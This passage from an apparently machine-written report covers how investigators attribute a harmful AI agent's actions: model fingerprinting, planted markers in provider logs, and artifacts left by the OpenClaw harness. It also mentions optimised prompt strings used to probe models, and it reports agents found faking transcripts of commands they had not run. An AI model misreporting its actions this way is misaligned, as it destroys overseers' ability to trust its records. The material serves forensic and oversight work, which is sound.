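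Both versions need the suspect's token probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them. They also work best when the investigator has the prompt, because the probabilities depend on everything in the model's context. If the operator's instructions are missing, Alder will probably assign its own text a lower probability than it did when writing it, so the second version could wrongly clear Alder.

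### Testing many samples together

An investigator with a large collection of outputs may want to know whether most of them came from the suspected system. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) introduces Anubis, a tool that tests this for computer code.

Anubis draws as many fresh samples from the suspected model as the investigator already has. It then sorts both collections into buckets by the probability the suspected model assigns to each sample, with each bucket covering a factor of two. If 40% of the fresh samples fall into the highest-probability buckets but only 10% of the investigator's samples do, the collections probably have different sources.

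Two models could still fill the buckets equally while preferring different programs within them. Anubis therefore also counts how often each program appears in the two collections. If it appears z₁ times in one and z₂ times in the other, the program contributes

((z₁ − z₂)² − z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ + z₂)

to a measure of the difference. Counts of 22 and 21 contribute about −1, while counts of 40 and 3 contribute about 31. Anubis rejects the suspect if either comparison shows too large a difference.

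In tests with DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma as suspects, Anubis distinguished collections that were at least 90% the suspect's work from collections that were at most 30% its work, with an AUROC above 0.9. This tolerance for mixed sources would help when several models took part in an incident. The rest of each collection always came from one other model, Stable-Code, so these tests don't cover cases where the other model is a relative of the suspect.

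The amount of evidence is a bigger problem. Each collection contained about 2,000 answers to the same short programming exercise, and an incident rarely leaves more than a few attempts at any one task. Anubis also requires the suspected system's probabilities. It is better suited to a company auditing a large body of generated code than to somebody with only the server log from one night.

### Questioning a live system

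If the suspected system is still running, an investigator may be able to question it. LLMmap is an early method for doing this, and later methods are usually compared with it. It sends a service eight questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Its developers looked for questions that different models answer differently but that a single model answers consistently under different settings.

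A fixed list of questions works badly on services that restrict what users can ask. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) found that one common safety filter flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions and another flagged four. When they paired each question with each of 18 specialised services, such as a medical assistant and a shopping assistant, a third filter rejected 133 of the 144 pairs as off-topic.

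AdaptPrint writes a question suited to the service and asks it of both the service and the candidate models. It then has the candidates continue the service's answer from partway through, and asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question. It picks the candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's. With 27 candidates, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 81% of the time, compared with 37% for LLMmap.

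AdaptPrint also returns "none of these" when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. Like other methods that rely on the gap between the top two scores, it may reject the true source if a close relative is also listed, or name a listed relative if the true source is an unlisted fine-tune. In a small test with two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked the original model first in 8 of 12 trials. The researchers count these trials as successes because they wanted to find the base model, but they would be errors for an investigator looking for the exact model.

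#### Is the suspect built on a known model?

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method for testing whether a suspect model derives from a particular base model. It starts with 300 pairs of similar words, such as "cat" and "dog". For each pair, it adds a string of tokens to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adjusts the string until the base model is slightly more likely to output one word than the other. A model built on the base usually keeps most of these small preferences, but there is no reason to expect them in an unrelated model.

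The investigator sends the 300 prompts to the suspect and calculates how often its preferences agree with the base model's. To find out how much agreement to expect by chance, Hu and colleagues measured it for 13 models not derived from any of the bases, then set the threshold for a match at 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If those models agreed with the base 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the threshold would be about 60%.

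They tried this on five base models and 693 suspects, some of which had undergone further training and some of which were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely to save memory:

| What the suspect returns | Change to the base model | Derivatives matched | Other models falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Further training | 90–97% | 0–0.6% |
| Token probabilities | Quantisation | 88–96% | 0–0.5% |
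| Text only | Further training | 87–96% | 0–1.5% |
| Text only | Quantisation | 81–98% | 0–1.2% |

LLMmap did worse in the same study. With only text available, it falsely identified Llama 3 8B as the base of 8% of the further-trained models and 56% of the quantised models that came from other bases.

These rates give likelihood ratios. In the test of further-trained models with Qwen3-8B as the base, LLMPrint used only text and matched 93.8% of derivatives and 1.5% of other models. A match is therefore about 63 times as likely from a Qwen3-8B derivative as from another model, and a failed match is about one-sixteenth as likely. These ratios apply only to comparisons with the kinds of other model tested, which all came from the other four bases. The test did not include close siblings, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

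A match has a ratio of about 1 between two derivatives of the same base, because LLMPrint is designed to match both. It even matched 64 of 70 merges of Llama 3 8B with other models. An investigator who gets a match should therefore report "Llama 3 8B or something built from it". A failed match is less conclusive for heavily altered models, since most of the derivatives LLMPrint missed had become much worse at standard tests of general ability.

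The threshold is also valid only for the exact procedure used to set it. When only text is available, LLMPrint repeats each prompt 100 times to estimate the preference. In one test, doubling the repeats to 200 raised the false match rate to 9.3%, so an investigator who changes the number of repeats should measure the error rates again. Building the prompts requires the base model's weights, so the method can't be used for closed models unless their developer helps.

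#### When questioning is possible

An investigator can question a public model, an open-weight model, or an agent that accepts messages, such as a customer-service bot. Questioning an unreleased prototype requires its developer's cooperation, and an agent that has finished its task may be unreachable. The model behind a service can also change between the incident and the questioning.

Even a perfect answer establishes only which model a service runs now, not that the service caused the incident. If the price-comparison firm falsely denied using Alder, questioning its agent could expose the lie, but the investigator would still need evidence connecting that agent to the cancelled orders.

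### Searching the provider's logs

A provider's logs can connect an agent to an account if someone can tell the provider what to search for. Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. The agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the signal should appear in the provider's log next to an account name.

In the wholesaler's case, the search would go like this:

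1. While the agent is still active, the wholesaler adds an invented part number, such as QX-7719-KD, to a page that the server sends only to that agent.
2. The server records that the agent received the page at 02:14:07.
3. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, asks each participating provider to search the inputs its models received between 02:13 and 02:16.
4. Each provider runs the search on its own systems, so nobody outside sees other customers' data. A provider that finds the part number can warn or suspend the account, or give the result to the authorised body.

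Planted text is easy to find word for word if it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a server's responses when the agent passed its input on unfiltered. Some agents shorten or summarise web pages before the model sees them, which can remove the planted text. Filenames and visible text survived this better than hidden fields and metadata.

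For agents that reword what they read, the researchers use a combination of ordinary properties instead, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech and a topic. Many sessions will contain one of these by chance, but few will contain most of a randomly chosen set within the same few minutes. A classifier checks each session for them:

| What the agent reads | Properties required | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases falsely matched |
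|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.2% |
| Pages in a hacking exercise | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The last false match rate is also rough, because it comes from only 150 sessions.

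A provider may have many sessions to search, so even a small false match rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations are active in the window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the true one. The stricter rule produces about 20 but has a one in five chance of missing the true session. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review.

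One match of this kind is not enough to justify suspending an account, but repeating the procedure would shorten the list. If the agent stays active and the investigator plants a new random combination, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations should match both times at the 1.5% rate, assuming the false matches are independent.

#### When the search finds nothing

A failed search clears a provider's models only if the signal would have reached them. Suppose an exact marker survives an agent's processing 99% of the time. If the provider's complete logs don't contain it, the likelihood ratio for that provider is about 0.01, which comes close to clearing it. If the marker survives only 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.4, which hardly helps. An operator who deliberately rewrites everything the agent reads can weaken both kinds of signal, but this usually makes the agent work less well.

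An AI model may still have been involved even if every participating provider searches and finds no match. The agent may be self-hosted, which puts it outside the scheme, or its provider may not take part. The wholesaler doesn't need to know which provider to ask if all the likely ones accept requests. Otherwise it has to guess, and a fingerprint that suggests a model family can help it decide where to send the first request.

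An agent that has already stopped can't read a newly planted signal. But Chocron and colleagues define an exact marker to include any long enough piece of the agent's input that is unique within the search window. By that definition, the wholesaler may already have hundreds of markers, because its server sent the agent a confirmation number for each cancelled order. A provider that still had its logs could search them for those numbers. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection in much the same way, by matching credentials and a hostname already in their records.

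A match should also be specific to the agent under investigation. If the marker is on a public page, an innocent agent may have read it too. A confirmation number that the server sent only in reply to the cancellation is much stronger evidence, because it ties the session containing it to the harmful action.

### What the agent's own machine records

Investigators may be able to identify the model from the operator's computer even when no provider cooperates. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what the harness OpenClaw leaves on disk in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

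Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder. A settings file names the configured model and its provider, and another file holds the credentials for the provider's service. Session transcripts contain the messages, each tool call with its result, and any change of model during the session, so an investigator can often tell which model was in use when the agent ran a particular command. If MJ Rathbun, the agent in the matplotlib case, did run on OpenClaw, its operator's machine probably held the name of its model, which nobody identified.

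Investigators may also be able to recover old settings. OpenClaw keeps backup copies of the settings file with the time of the last change. If the incident happened on 10 June and the copies date from 2 June and 12 June, the 2 June copy is the best guide to the settings in effect at the time. Deleting a session renames its transcript file and removes it from an index, but doesn't erase the transcript.

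The runtime logs are much easier to lose. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts. Restarting the agent to see what it does may destroy evidence, so an investigator should copy the disk first.

Those logs are also one of the few ways to check the transcripts. A tool call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests somebody has altered the transcript. After a day or so, this comparison may no longer be possible, and a transcript with a missing command could look complete.

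OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the exact text the model received at each step, and it can record only as much of the model's reasoning as the provider returns, which for some models is a summary. The model name it records is the one the operator requested, so it can't show whether a reseller supplied a different model or the provider had moved a general name to a new version. The machine is therefore better evidence of the harness and the operator than of the exact model version, for which the provider's records are better.

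An investigator may rerun a suspected agent to confirm the findings, but a replay that takes a different route is weak evidence that the agent did not cause the incident. Gruber and Hilgert found that identical requests could leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. Settings and folder layouts stayed the same between runs, but the choice of tools varied.

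### Missing and altered records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend first collecting the evidence that will disappear soonest, starting with the contents of a running system's memory. The next steps depend on the investigator's access. A provider can preserve the weights and training data, an operator can copy its logs and freeze its settings, and an outsider can save the outputs, their times and the stated model version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that outsiders still have no standard way to get evidence from a provider.

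They also recommend that providers hash and sign what they preserve. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the hash taken on the day of collection still matches a year later, nobody has altered the copy. A match doesn't show that the record was accurate to begin with. METR's investigators found agents that had made transcripts show commands they had not run, and a matching hash of such a transcript would show only that the false version hadn't changed since it was collected.

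Two records kept by different parties are stronger evidence than two copies of one record. If the operator's transcript shows a cancellation at 02:14:07 and the wholesaler's server logged the same order number at the same second, anyone faking the match would have had to falsify both records or copy one from the other. The investigator should get each party's records before showing either party the other's.

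A missing record is evidence only if the investigator should have been able to find it. Suppose a provider keeps logs for 30 days and the wholesaler requests them 45 days after the incident. The logs would be gone whether or not Alder was involved, so their absence has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the wholesaler requests them on day 10 and one hour is missing from otherwise complete logs, the investigator has a reason to ask why, though a technical fault could explain the gap.

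#### Identifiers and incident reports

Some of this searching would be unnecessary if agents attached an identifier to their requests. The wholesaler could then read the identifier in its own log and contact the issuer. Anyone can copy a plain label, as the harness Pi does when it identifies itself as Claude Code, so the wholesaler would need a way to check the identifier with the issuer. Chocron and colleagues designed their log search to work without requiring every operator to register or constantly reveal its identity, so it can also find agents that carry no identifier.

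Legal reporting duties help outsiders less directly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider can report only an incident that it has connected with its own system, and the wholesaler is still trying to make that connection. The duty could help if an authority received reports from both sides and noticed that the times and order numbers matched. An agent that collects prices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though, so the wholesaler shouldn't expect a report.

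### How to state the finding

Most of this evidence supports some parts of an identification more than others, so a single statement such as "Alder, 90%" hides what the investigator knows. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list standards for communicating uncertainty as a gap in the field. Until there are some, an investigator can at least give a separate finding for the family, version, harness and operator. In the wholesaler's case, the report might change like this as evidence arrives:

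| Question | From the wholesaler's records alone | After a provider finds the order numbers in its logs |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Probably Alder, but possibly a model trained on its outputs | Alder, almost certain |
| Model version | Not determined | June version, almost certain if the log names a fixed version |
| Harness | One of two free programs | One of the two, probable from the instructions in the log |
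| Operator | Not determined | The price-comparison firm, probable unless somebody else used its account |

The probabilities for the model family and version must be consistent. If the model is 90% likely to belong to the Alder family, and 60% likely to be the June version if it does, then it is 54% likely to be Alder's June version. Identifying the harness and identifying the operator each require separate evidence. A provider's log can show which model version was used but not whether a thief was using the account.

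For each finding, the investigator should also state which alternatives were considered. Another expert can then check a claim such as "The trace fits Alder June 30 times better than it fits eleven unrelated commercial models," and can see that nobody compared Alder June with Alder May.

The finding "not in our reference set" means that the evidence was good enough to recognise the listed systems but fits none of them, which is a reason to look for a system that nobody has listed. "We can't tell" gives no such reason, because it means that the evidence was too short, damaged or ambiguous to decide. Reporting both as "unidentified" would hide this difference.

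The strength of a rejection as evidence depends on the condition of the trace. Suppose a method rejects 60% of traces from outside sources and 5% of traces from listed ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of an outside source. If 30% of such cases have an outside source, a rejection raises the probability of one to 84%. Now suppose the trace is a translated text, and the method rejects 50% of translated texts from listed systems and still 60% of those from outside sources. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a rejection raises the probability from 30% to only 34%.

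A report that no listed system matches should include the list, its date, and how often the method wrongly rejects listed systems on evidence in similar condition. For example: "The requests don't match any of the 14 models on our list of 1 August, in either of the two harnesses we tested. The method wrongly rejects about 5% of sessions from those models under these conditions." The investigator should also keep the original trace, since the system that produced it may become available for comparison later.
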